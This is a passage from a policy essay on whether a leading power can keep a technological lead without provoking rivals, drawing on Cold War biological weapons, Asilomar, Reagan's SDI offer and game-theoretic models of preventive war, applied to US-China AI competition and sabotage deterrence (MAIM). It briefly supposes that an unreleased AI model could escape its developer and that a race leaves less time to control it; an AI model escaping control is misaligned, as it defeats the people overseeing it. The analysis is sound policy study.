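The size of the United States' lead in biological weapons in the 1960s is hard to judge because Western governments knew little about the Soviet programme. The Americans had manufactured several kinds of germ and run tests over the Pacific to see how they would spread. The Soviet Union had been working on weapons from natural germs since the 1920s. The clearest American lead was in research, because Lysenko had set Soviet genetics back so far.

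On 25 November 1969 President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without asking for anything in return. In a statement that the Meselson Archive reproduces, he renounced all biological warfare, limited research to defensive measures such as immunisation, and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks. A few months later he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things make. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits that decision to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson.

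The United States gave up fairly little, because germs are slow and hard to aim and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some of the advisers who favoured stopping also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This is a good reason for a leading state to stop, because other states can learn from its research even if it never uses the weapon.

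The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, forbids its members to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet government opposed inspections on its territory, and the United States had little to bargain with because it had already given up its own biological weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

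The Soviet Union signed the treaty and agreed to be one of its three official custodians, then secretly broke it by expanding its own programme, as Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand*. According to *Biological Weapons in Soviet Union* (Zilinskas, 2016), the government had decided between 1969 and 1971 to use genetic engineering to create new strains for military use. Leading Soviet biologists supported this partly because a military purpose was the best way to get money to rebuild their science.

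In 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but did much of the secret work on biological weapons. Its scientists developed germs that resisted antibiotics, and the wider programme could produce smallpox and anthrax by the ton. Perhaps 60,000 people worked on the programme at its peak.

American restraint failed to reassure the Soviet Union partly because Soviet officials couldn't verify it. Vaccine research needs many of the same germs and laboratories as weapons research, so a defensive programme can look like a disguised offensive one. Soviet officials who later defected said that many of their colleagues assumed the Americans were still making weapons in secret. The United States may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI used a double agent to feed Moscow false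 reports of a hidden American programme, though their effect is unclear.

Believing Nixon might not have changed the Soviet decision either. If the Americans were cheating, the Soviet Union needed weapons to match theirs, and if they had really stopped, it could become the only great power with modern biological weapons. A leader's restraint may make a follower feel safer, but it also gives the follower more to gain by going ahead.

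The lack of verification made cheating much easier to hide. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible. The United States suspected a weapons plant but couldn't prove it. The dispute lasted until the 1990s, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible, and a team led by Meselson showed that most of the victims were directly downwind of the plant.

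Inspectors might not have found Biopreparat without help, because its laboratories were spread among institutes that looked ordinary, but they learned a lot once they knew where to go. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. Although their hosts had cleaned up beforehand, the visitors left convinced that Biopreparat was a weapons programme.

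Soviet experts toured American sites that December, 22 years after Nixon's announcement. One of them, Ken Alibek, later wrote that the visit convinced him the American programme really had ended. Alibek moved to the United States soon afterwards, which gave him a reason to tell a story Americans would like.

### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

In 1972 and 1973, researchers in California developed the main methods for making recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Their lead over Western Europe was short because good laboratories there could quickly repeat published work, but their lead over Soviet biologists was several years.

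In July 1974 a group of leading American researchers asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most, because they feared accidentally creating a new disease. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Company and government representatives also came, as did 16 journalists (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). The participants agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the likely danger.

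In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines. They required two kinds of barrier. The first was the laboratory, which ranged from an ordinary bench for the safest work to a sealed suite for the most dangerous. The second was the organism, a bacterium that scientists had weakened so that it needed chemicals it couldn't get in the human gut and would die if someone swallowed it. Drexler later proposed much the same thing for replicators, with his synthetic "vitamin". For the time being, the guidelines also prohibited releasing altered organisms into the environment.

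Other countries adopted similar rules quite willingly. The Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide* describes the American guidelines as the first specifically for this kind of research, and the reference article *Asilomar Conference* says they were highly influential abroad. But Europeans did more than follow the American lead. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) find in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that the European Molecular Biology Organization played a key role in producing guidelines on both sides of the ocean. Britain had also begun its own official review in 1974, and set up a national committee to advise on experiments.

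Scientists had good reasons to comply. An accident would hurt the people in the laboratory first. Researchers also depended on grants and publishing, so a funder could cut off anyone who broke the rules, and colleagues could see from researchers' papers which experiments they had done.

None of this affected secret military laboratories, which don't need grants and don't publish their best work. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar less than a year after their government had created Biopreparat. The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda. This probably made agreement easier, but it also meant the agreement didn't cover the people most likely to create a dangerous organism on purpose.

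American companies were partly outside the rules too, because the NIH's guidelines bound only researchers the agency funded. Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and in 1976 one of the technique's inventors co-founded Genentech. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard team using natural human DNA had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's former germ warfare centre. Genentech used chemically made DNA, which the guidelines didn't restrict in the same way, and won in 1978. Chemically made DNA had other advantages, so the rules weren't the only reason Genentech won. But university scientists had reason to fear that their caution would help a company get ahead.

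The strict rules lasted only a few years. In a personal history held by the National Library of Medicine, a participant describes 30 months of "unprecedented curtailment of experimentation in biology" before revised rules took effect in January 1979. The NIH relaxed the precautions because experiments had suggested that most of the work was much safer than feared.

No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the approach taken at Asilomar would contain a large danger, because most of the dangers turned out to be small. Asilomar is better evidence that scientists will accept a pause of several months when they don't know how dangerous their work is.

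### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme into shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Neither side had a working system, so any American lead was in research, and estimates of that lead differed. CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* found that the Soviet Union trailed in most of the important technologies and had little confidence that it could compete over the next decade. But Gertz, a reporter for The Washington Times, described a CIA paper from March 1985 that rated Soviet work on lasers and other beam weapons as level with American work or well ahead of it.

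The system would also have depended on an enormous amount of software. David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from an official advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could trust software that they couldn't test in a real nuclear attack. America's lead in software didn't mean its programmers could build what Reagan wanted.

Reagan wanted to share the defences once they worked, so that neither side would need to fear the other's shield. This was close to Drexler's hope for active shields. The most serious offer came in 1986, the year Drexler's book appeared. In December 1985 Reagan's science adviser, Jay Keyworth, had suggested that the two countries jointly control defences in space. The CIA's *Sharing SDI* (1986) shows that by May the White House had ordered a study of how to share them.

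The study found serious problems with Keyworth's plan. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, Reagan's national security adviser told him that joint control could let the Soviet Union secretly disable the system or learn how to defeat it. Officials had drawn up criteria for a better plan, under which sharing had to persuade Moscow that the United States didn't want superiority. It also had to be "Consistent with U.S. technology transfer policy", which existed largely to keep advanced technology away from Moscow. Meeting both criteria would have been very hard.

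The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes another, more gradual proposal from 1986. Each side would invite the other to watch its tests, neither would deploy defences before they had agreed to reduce their missiles, and whichever side had a working system would then share it.

Reagan made his offer in person to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in Iceland on 11 October. According to the American record, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he proposed a treaty that would commit the United States to sharing the benefits of the defences as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He reminded Gorbachev that the United States had once offered to give up its atomic monopoly when it "could have dictated to the whole world", and Gorbachev said he would like to turn to his next question.

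Gorbachev told Reagan that he couldn't take the offer seriously. He said the United States wouldn't sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even "milk factories", so sharing its most advanced technology would be a second American Revolution, and that wouldn't happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought the benefits wouldn't be shared. Gorbachev said he didn't think Reagan knew what the project contained.

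Gorbachev also had military reasons for opposing SDI. In a letter to Reagan before the summit, published by the National Security Archive, he had called the American plans "a bypass route to securing military superiority". A shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, so it could make such a strike look safer. Yet at Reykjavik he said that SDI was "not of military concern", because the Soviet Union would answer it differently. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) say in *The Reykjavik File* that his scientists had told him decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply. The two positions are consistent if he thought he could defeat the shield but didn't want to pay for doing so or risk being wrong.

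At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came very close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons within ten years. They failed because Gorbachev wanted testing for SDI, the planned American missile shield, confined to the laboratory for those ten years, and Reagan refused. According to the Soviet record, *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (National Security Archive, 1986), Gorbachev said that Moscow would call him a fool if he destroyed Soviet missiles while the Americans prepared a shield in space, and Reagan said that his critics would accuse him of breaking his promise to the American people. Both men were probably right about how people at home would react.

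Reagan's offer seemed sincere to Savranskaya and Blanton, who ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted it. The American government would then have had to honor it despite strong opposition from its own military and officials, and Poindexter's criteria suggest it would have struggled to do so. But Gorbachev would have given up little by accepting if he could have delayed his missile cuts until the sharing began, and he never tested whether Reagan would agree to that.

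By the end of October Gorbachev was ready to allow some tests outside the laboratory, though not in space. But the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, soon weakened Reagan and forced Poindexter out. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* records that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained at a later meeting that the United States had offered sharing and a ten-year delay and was "scorned".

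The United States and the Soviet Union made progress on arms control after they stopped linking every issue to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American missile shield. In December 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each sent inspectors to the other's sites. The United States never built or shared the shield.

### Why the offers failed

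Baruch and Reagan both asked the Soviet Union to give up something important before it could be sure of getting anything back. The leading state can promise to share later, but the other state cannot enforce the promise, especially after it has opened its mines or destroyed its missiles. Later governments also have to keep the promise. Reagan had just over two years left in office when he offered to share a system that might take ten years to build.

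American policy on related subjects also contradicted the offers. Gorbachev judged Reagan's promise by what the United States was willing to sell him that year. Any strategy that protects a lead with export controls while promising to share the benefits faces the same difficulty.

Nixon's renunciation avoided the problem of who should go first because he asked for nothing in return. The United States did stop, but this neither persuaded the Soviet Union to stop nor gave it a reason to. The geneticists succeeded because other scientists already wanted protection from accidents, and the only disadvantage to a laboratory of taking precautions was some lost time.

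None of the four leads gave the leader a working defence before its rival caught up. Four years of atomic monopoly produced no protection against atomic bombs, and SDI never produced a shield against a Soviet attack. These cases therefore offer no successful precedent for building defences during a lead, which is the main use Drexler proposes for one, though he could reasonably answer that neither project had automated engineers.

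These are only four cases, and in three of them the rival was the Soviet Union, a secretive dictatorship. Stalin and Brezhnev might have rejected any American offer, however well designed.

### Software that anyone can copy, and companies that nobody elected

A lead in software is easier to lose than the American lead in atomic weapons was, because software can be copied. Even with the bomb design they got from the spy Klaus Fuchs, Soviet scientists needed years to find uranium, build a reactor and make plutonium, whereas a stolen AI model is ready to run. The nuclear comparison fits AI chips better than AI models, because a country that steals a chip design still has to manufacture the chips.

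Defensive software would be far easier to share than space lasers, since a copy costs almost nothing. Gorbachev's doubt that the equipment would ever arrive would matter less, because the leading state could hand over a program that already works. But Poindexter's other worry would remain. A rival with its own copy could study it for weaknesses in private, and the leading state couldn't take it back.

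Giving up software would be harder to prove than giving up germ weapons. The United States could destroy its germ stocks and let Soviet visitors walk through the empty buildings. When a company deletes a model, nobody can tell from the deletion whether another copy exists.

Restraint is harder to arrange when private firms do the work. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an order because the government owned it. The head of an AI company can stop only that company's work, and a competitor may take its customers. The closest parallel is Asilomar, where researchers also restrained themselves before any law required it. But those researchers depended on public grants, which gave the NIH a way to enforce its rules. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, much as Genentech did, so a funding agency has no similar way to enforce rules on them.

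*Asilomar Conference* says that later rules from the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency made private biotechnology firms comply. These agencies could keep a product off the market, which mattered to a company as losing a grant mattered to a professor. A similar power over AI models would have to cover a company's internal use as well as sales, because an unreleased model can escape or speed up work on its successor.

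## When does a lead provoke rivals?

A lead is most likely to provoke an attack when the rival expects to fall far behind soon and thinks it can still prevent this without suffering unbearable harm. The size of the lead matters less than how quickly it is growing. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a full-scale war would be disastrous for whichever of them started it. Sabotage would do the attacker far less harm, which makes it the more likely form of attack. So far, China's known responses to American restrictions have been mostly economic.

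### The security dilemma

A state can alarm its rivals without meaning them any harm. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the example of the British navy in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Britain needed a fleet strong enough to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. British leaders often overlooked this, but when Germany built a powerful fleet, they saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain.

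How bad the dilemma gets depends on two conditions. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If attack has the advantage, a state has to spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, so arms races get worse. Each side also has a reason to strike first in a crisis. If defence has the advantage, a state can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the race dies down.

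Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than the facts. In 1914 European governments thought attack had the advantage and hurried to move first, but trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defence.

The other condition is whether rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. Forts can't be used to invade, for example, so a country that builds only forts shows that it has no plans to attack. Few weapons are that easy to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt used them to cover its attack on Israel in 1973.

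### AI and biotechnology under the two conditions

AI does badly on both conditions, at least in hacking. Fixes are slow to reach users, while an attacker can strike without warning. Jervis thought weapons that depend on surprise were almost always offensive. Defenders may eventually gain the advantage, since they can use AI to search their software for flaws before releasing it, but that could take years.

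Defensive AI is also very hard to tell from offensive AI, because the same model can do both jobs and the same chips can run a chatbot or plan a military campaign. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection co-published by the American research institute RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare AI with nuclear technology, much as Drexler did. Civilian and military AI overlap so much that inspectors would need access to each side's military and commercial secrets.

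An American company's assurances can't fully solve this problem either. The company may intend a new model to write software and design drugs, but developers often don't know what a model can do until they've trained it. Chinese planners therefore have reason to worry about a large training run even if they believe what the company says about the model's purpose.

Biotechnology differs on the first condition. A germ can spread faster than researchers can develop a vaccine, which helps an attacker who only wants to kill people. But germs are hard to aim, can't hold territory and may infect the attacker's own population, so a great power would gain little by striking first with them.

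Defensive work is as hard to tell from offensive work in biotechnology as in AI, since vaccine research can look like weapons research. Better ventilation and early detection of outbreaks are more clearly defensive, like forts, because nobody can attack with them. Even these could help an aggressor by protecting its own people from a germ it released. Jervis similarly notes that forts can serve an aggressor, since Hitler built them as well as the French.

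### Why a weakening state might attack

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states may fight even if they understand one another perfectly, whereas the security dilemma is usually explained by their uncertainty about one another's motives. A state that is about to become stronger might like to promise not to use its strength to demand more, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Its rival may then attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Fear of the peace terms it would have to accept later is reason enough, even if the rival doesn't expect an invasion.

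Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to push Austria too hard in the Balkans, but it would have had every reason to break that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, though it didn't cause the First World War by itself.

A simple calculation shows when attacking makes sense for a rival. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it from then on. The rival would win with probability p₁ now and p₂ later, and war reduces its payoff by c. The rival weights the future by d and the present by 1 − d. Attacking now is therefore worth p₁ − c to the rival.

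If it waits, the most the leader can offer it today is everything, which is worth 1 − d. Later, the leader will offer only what the rival could get by fighting, which is p₂ − c, or nothing if fighting would be worth less than nothing. The rival attacks if:

p₁ − c > (1 − d) + d × max(p₂ − c, 0)

Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and d is 0.9. The rival then attacks if war costs less than 0.3. At a cost of 0.05, for example, attacking is worth 0.35 and waiting is worth 0.145. At a cost of 0.35, attacking is worth only 0.05 and waiting is worth 0.1, so the rival waits.

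Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the more general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides save by avoiding war. In his version, the rival can expect better terms later because the leader would also make concessions to avoid war. The rival's later share can be as high as p₂ plus the leader's cost of war. This makes attack less likely, but it doesn't change either result above unless war is fairly costly for the leader. A rival whose cost of war is 0.05 still attacks as long as the leader's cost is below about 0.18, and one whose cost is 0.35 waits in both versions.

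How fast the rival's chance of winning falls matters a great deal in both versions. If it fell from 0.4 to 0.1 in six equal steps, the rival would lose less at every step by waiting than by attacking, even with war costs of only 0.05 on each side.

Secrecy also affects whether a lead provokes rivals. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that a state wouldn't start a military build-up if a rival could see it coming and would attack to stop it. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the other side is doing. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro says that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a government can choose not to make, and few come from economic growth.

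Frontier AI fits this argument only partly. Companies announce most of their models, but often use the best ones internally for months first. Companies also build models mainly to make money, and they have much less reason than a government to worry about provoking a war.

### What nuclear weapons change

A nuclear war could easily do more harm than everything in dispute is worth. If c is 1 and p₁ is still 0.4, attacking is worth −0.6. A rival would then attack only if it expected peace under the leader to be even worse than war, perhaps because its rulers thought they would lose their lives as well as their power. A leader that talks about bringing down a rival's government makes this fear more reasonable.

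Nuclear weapons also protect a weaker state in peacetime. If war would do the leader great harm, Powell's version implies that the leader has to offer the rival decent terms, however far behind the rival is. Jervis thought nuclear deterrence had much the same effect as an advantage for defence. Neither side can protect its cities, but both can be fairly secure at once because neither gains by attacking.

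AI would undermine nuclear deterrence if it let one country destroy another's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory of war to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. It argues that there is a significant risk of an attack before one state develops superintelligence.

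Fearon himself is less worried, and argues in his chapter of the RAND collection that AI is unlikely to make either a disarming strike or a perfect defence possible. An attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons near the attacker's cities. Even North Korea, with its tiny economy, is quite secure against an American invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

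This argument is fairly convincing about what AI could do, but leaders act on their beliefs about it, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Reactions short of an attack can be dangerous too. Fearon thinks concern about American missile defences contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. China is already expanding its nuclear arsenal, for several reasons. The Pentagon estimates that China had about 600 warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. A larger arsenal makes a preventive war less attractive to both sides, but it would also make any nuclear war worse.

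Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what would make such an attack more likely. According to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, they find that the odds depend heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Persuading leaders that AI will transform the world may make them take its dangers seriously, but it also gives them a reason to attack a rival that is ahead.

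### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will stop a rival's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google and chairs SCSP, the policy group that helped pay for ASPI's tracker. When the paper came out, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which sold services to AI companies and the Pentagon.

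Superintelligence Strategy, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that countries can deter each other from building an AI that would let one of them dominate the rest. If one country tried, its rivals could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt the AI's training, then attack the data centres with malware and finally with missiles. Each country would know this and so wouldn't try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It argues that the United States and China are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. It still recommends that the United States compete, and that it keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

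If they are right, there is a limit to how far any country can push its lead. The United States might stay several months ahead for years, but trying to turn that lead into lasting military superiority would invite sabotage. Amodei's coalition is supposed to gain a clear military advantage, so Beijing could see it as just such an attempt.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be far riskier.

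Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, examine the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction, which is weaker than the name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack first and judge when an ordinary commercial project has become a bid for dominance. A mistake could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

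In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the American think tank IAPS says that China would probably notice in time if the decisive advances took months or years. China might miss an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms, though IAPS would find one surprising after such steady progress.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence, because deterrence would slow both sides and remove much of the reason to race. But it argues that sabotage probably couldn't stop AI permanently, since the knowledge would survive and work could restart. It also notes that deterrence could become unstable if developers protected their projects so well that malware and spies no longer worked, because missiles would then be the only threat left. Better security against theft, which the leader needs to keep its lead, could therefore make a crisis more dangerous.

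Sabotage is also easy to deny. A failed training run might have an ordinary cause, and a government that can't prove who was responsible will struggle to punish anyone. This makes small attacks more tempting and the threat of retaliation less convincing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says MAIM started a necessary debate but recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

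### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a US race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating. They accept the assumption, used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But that advantage would give a rival that wants to survive a strong reason to attack before the leader builds it. A race also leaves less time to learn how to control the system. And if the leader does win and keep control, whoever commands the system may be too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

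They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather stop if the other stops too, and races only because it fears that the other won't. Reliable information about the other side could therefore end the dilemma. It wouldn't by itself end a prisoner's dilemma, because there each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

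Which description fits depends on how dangerous leaders think winning would be. Suppose stopping together is worth half as much to a country as winning safely, and a disaster is worth nothing. Stopping together is then the better choice only if building the system alone has more than a 50% chance of ending in disaster, whether through war or loss of control. If stopping together is worth 80% as much as winning safely, the risk only has to exceed 20%. A leader who thinks the risk is close to zero will see a prisoner's dilemma regardless of what they learn about the rival.

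Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation is achievable. Fearon's work gives them some support, because he thinks two states should easily solve a pure trust dilemma by talking. But his work also suggests that trust is seldom the only problem. Each government has to worry that the other, or its successor, will start again once it is stronger.

Their argument is strongest against an all-out race for dominance. It is weaker against a modest lead used for caution, provided the rival can tell the two apart. Drexler wanted something closer to the modest lead.

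### What China has done

China has answered American restrictions with restrictions of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, and dominates the supply of several other minerals. In July 2023, nine months after the first country-wide American chip controls, it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington tightened the chip controls again, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

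In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. It was responding to American tariffs, not to chip controls, but this was the most effective step so far. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it ran short of magnets.

That October, soon after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced much wider controls. These covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, and required case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. The Ministry of Commerce said the measures weren't a ban and it would approve legitimate civilian exports. Three weeks later Xi and Trump met in South Korea, and each side suspended its latest restrictions for a year.

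This looks like ordinary bargaining, with each government hurting the other's industry until both agreed to stop, and it is much less extreme than a preventive attack. But it means the democracies can't assume that only they will restrict supplies. The United States reacted to the loss of rare earths much as China had reacted to the loss of chips, by trying to produce its own. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the main American rare-earth mining company.

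China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the chip controls and has continued since. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that the country should rely on itself in AI and overcome its problems with advanced chips and basic software. This is a fairly unthreatening response to a lead, but if China depends less on trade with the democracies, it has less to lose by fighting them.

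Taiwan makes this more serious, because its factories produce most of the world's advanced chips and Beijing claims the island. If China can't buy those chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories. Access to chips is only one of many reasons for China not to invade, so the effect is probably small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more broadly that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

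Not all of China's actions have been competitive. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Chinese experts and officials have begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. In February 2025 several institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in talks with foreign safety institutes. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist. When the paper was written, the association didn't seem to be set up to test frontier models itself, and its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

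### What China says about pacing

In his pacing essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for China's cooperation but also for continued chip controls, and warned that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) shows that China's Foreign Ministry responded mainly to the request for controls. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

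The Communist Party newspaper Global Times was harsher. Its editorial called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", according to the Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Global Times argued that the essay appeared to be about global security but was really full of measures to contain China.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published one that accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back innovation elsewhere and warned of the risks from foreign organisations with advanced AI. Officials on both sides now describe the other side's AI as a danger.

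We can't tell from these statements what Chinese leaders privately believe. Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September and were expected to discuss AI, so Beijing had a reason to take a firm public position. Global Times is also often more aggressive than Chinese diplomats. But Jervis would have predicted the complaint. Amodei presents chip controls as protection for the democracies during a slowdown, while the newspaper sees them as a plan to keep China behind permanently.

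American politicians gave Beijing little reason to read the proposal more generously. The day after the essay came out, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official who believed him would conclude that China loses if it comes second.

### Is a narrow lead more dangerous than a wide one?

Many supporters of a lead, including Drexler and Anthropic, think a narrow one is the real danger, because it causes panic or carelessness. Part of the reason, according to Jervis, is that a state with a large margin of safety can wait to see what a suspicious move means, because one mistake won't destroy it. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to survive even if the Soviet Union built one first, while supporters of the programme thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly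 be catastrophic.

A narrow lead can also tempt the leading country to attack. At least one American analyst has suggested that the United States should consider strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough put China close to artificial general intelligence.

Jervis also saw that if a state is safe because it is much stronger than everyone else, others will worry about what it might do with its strength and will arm themselves. He thought it was best if a state could survive being cheated but would still lose a lot if cooperation collapsed. A leader with an overwhelming advantage in AI might lose very little from such a collapse.

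The calculation above helps separate these arguments. This table assumes that war reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.05 and that future payoffs have a weight of 0.9.

| Situation | Possible attacker | Its chance of winning, now and later | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead that stays narrow | Follower | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.415 | No |
| Wide lead that stays wide | Follower | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.145 | No |
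| Lead that widens slowly | Follower | 0.4, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | No |
| Lead that widens suddenly | Follower | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.145 | Yes |
| Leader about to fall behind | Leader | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.415 | Yes |

A stable lead, whether narrow or wide, gives no one a reason to attack. The danger comes from sudden change. Supporters of a wide lead are right that it is safer than a close race in which the two sides might swap places. But as critics point out, a rival has the most reason to act while the lead is widening. The table assumes far smaller losses from war than nuclear powers would suffer, so the results fit sabotage and other limited attacks better than full-scale war.

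Experts also disagree about how fast the change should happen. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before powerful AI arrives, when each side has to guess what the other has, so she suggests that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is the problem, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. The calculation mostly supports Brundage, since a faster race makes a sudden shift in power more likely. Kreps could be right if openness removed enough uncertainty, but companies and governments tend to become more secretive as competition increases.

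How threatening a lead is also depends on how fast AI is improving. A six-month lead would worry China little if AI improved slowly, but a great deal if six months were enough to go from a useful hacking tool to one that could disable most of China's military networks. If AI has started to speed up its own development, as Amodei says, a lead could become much more threatening without getting any longer.

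Anthropic expects AI to transform the world by 2028, so reaching its target of a 12 to 24 month lead would mean widening the lead quickly, while each extra month mattered more and more. In the table, the follower attacks in roughly this situation.

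## Can a leading coalition reassure its rivals without giving up the lead?

A leading coalition could probably convince its rivals that it is keeping some specific promises, such as a limit on very large training runs. Convincing them that it will never use its lead against them is much harder, because nobody can inspect a future government's intentions.

### Drexler's four terms

Drexler made four suggestions for keeping the lead without alarming the Soviet Union. The institutions in charge of the technology should be open and have aims that are hard to change. They should offer the Soviet Union a role. Other countries should be able to inspect the designs of the defences. And the democracies should avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory.

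He hoped that institutions with "great built-in inertia" would give even opponents some confidence. Today that would take a treaty, or laws that the next president can't easily undo. The American record is mixed, since the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Companies have tried something similar on a smaller scale, and Amodei points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. But the Chinese government has little reason to rely on a trust set up under American law to supervise an American company.

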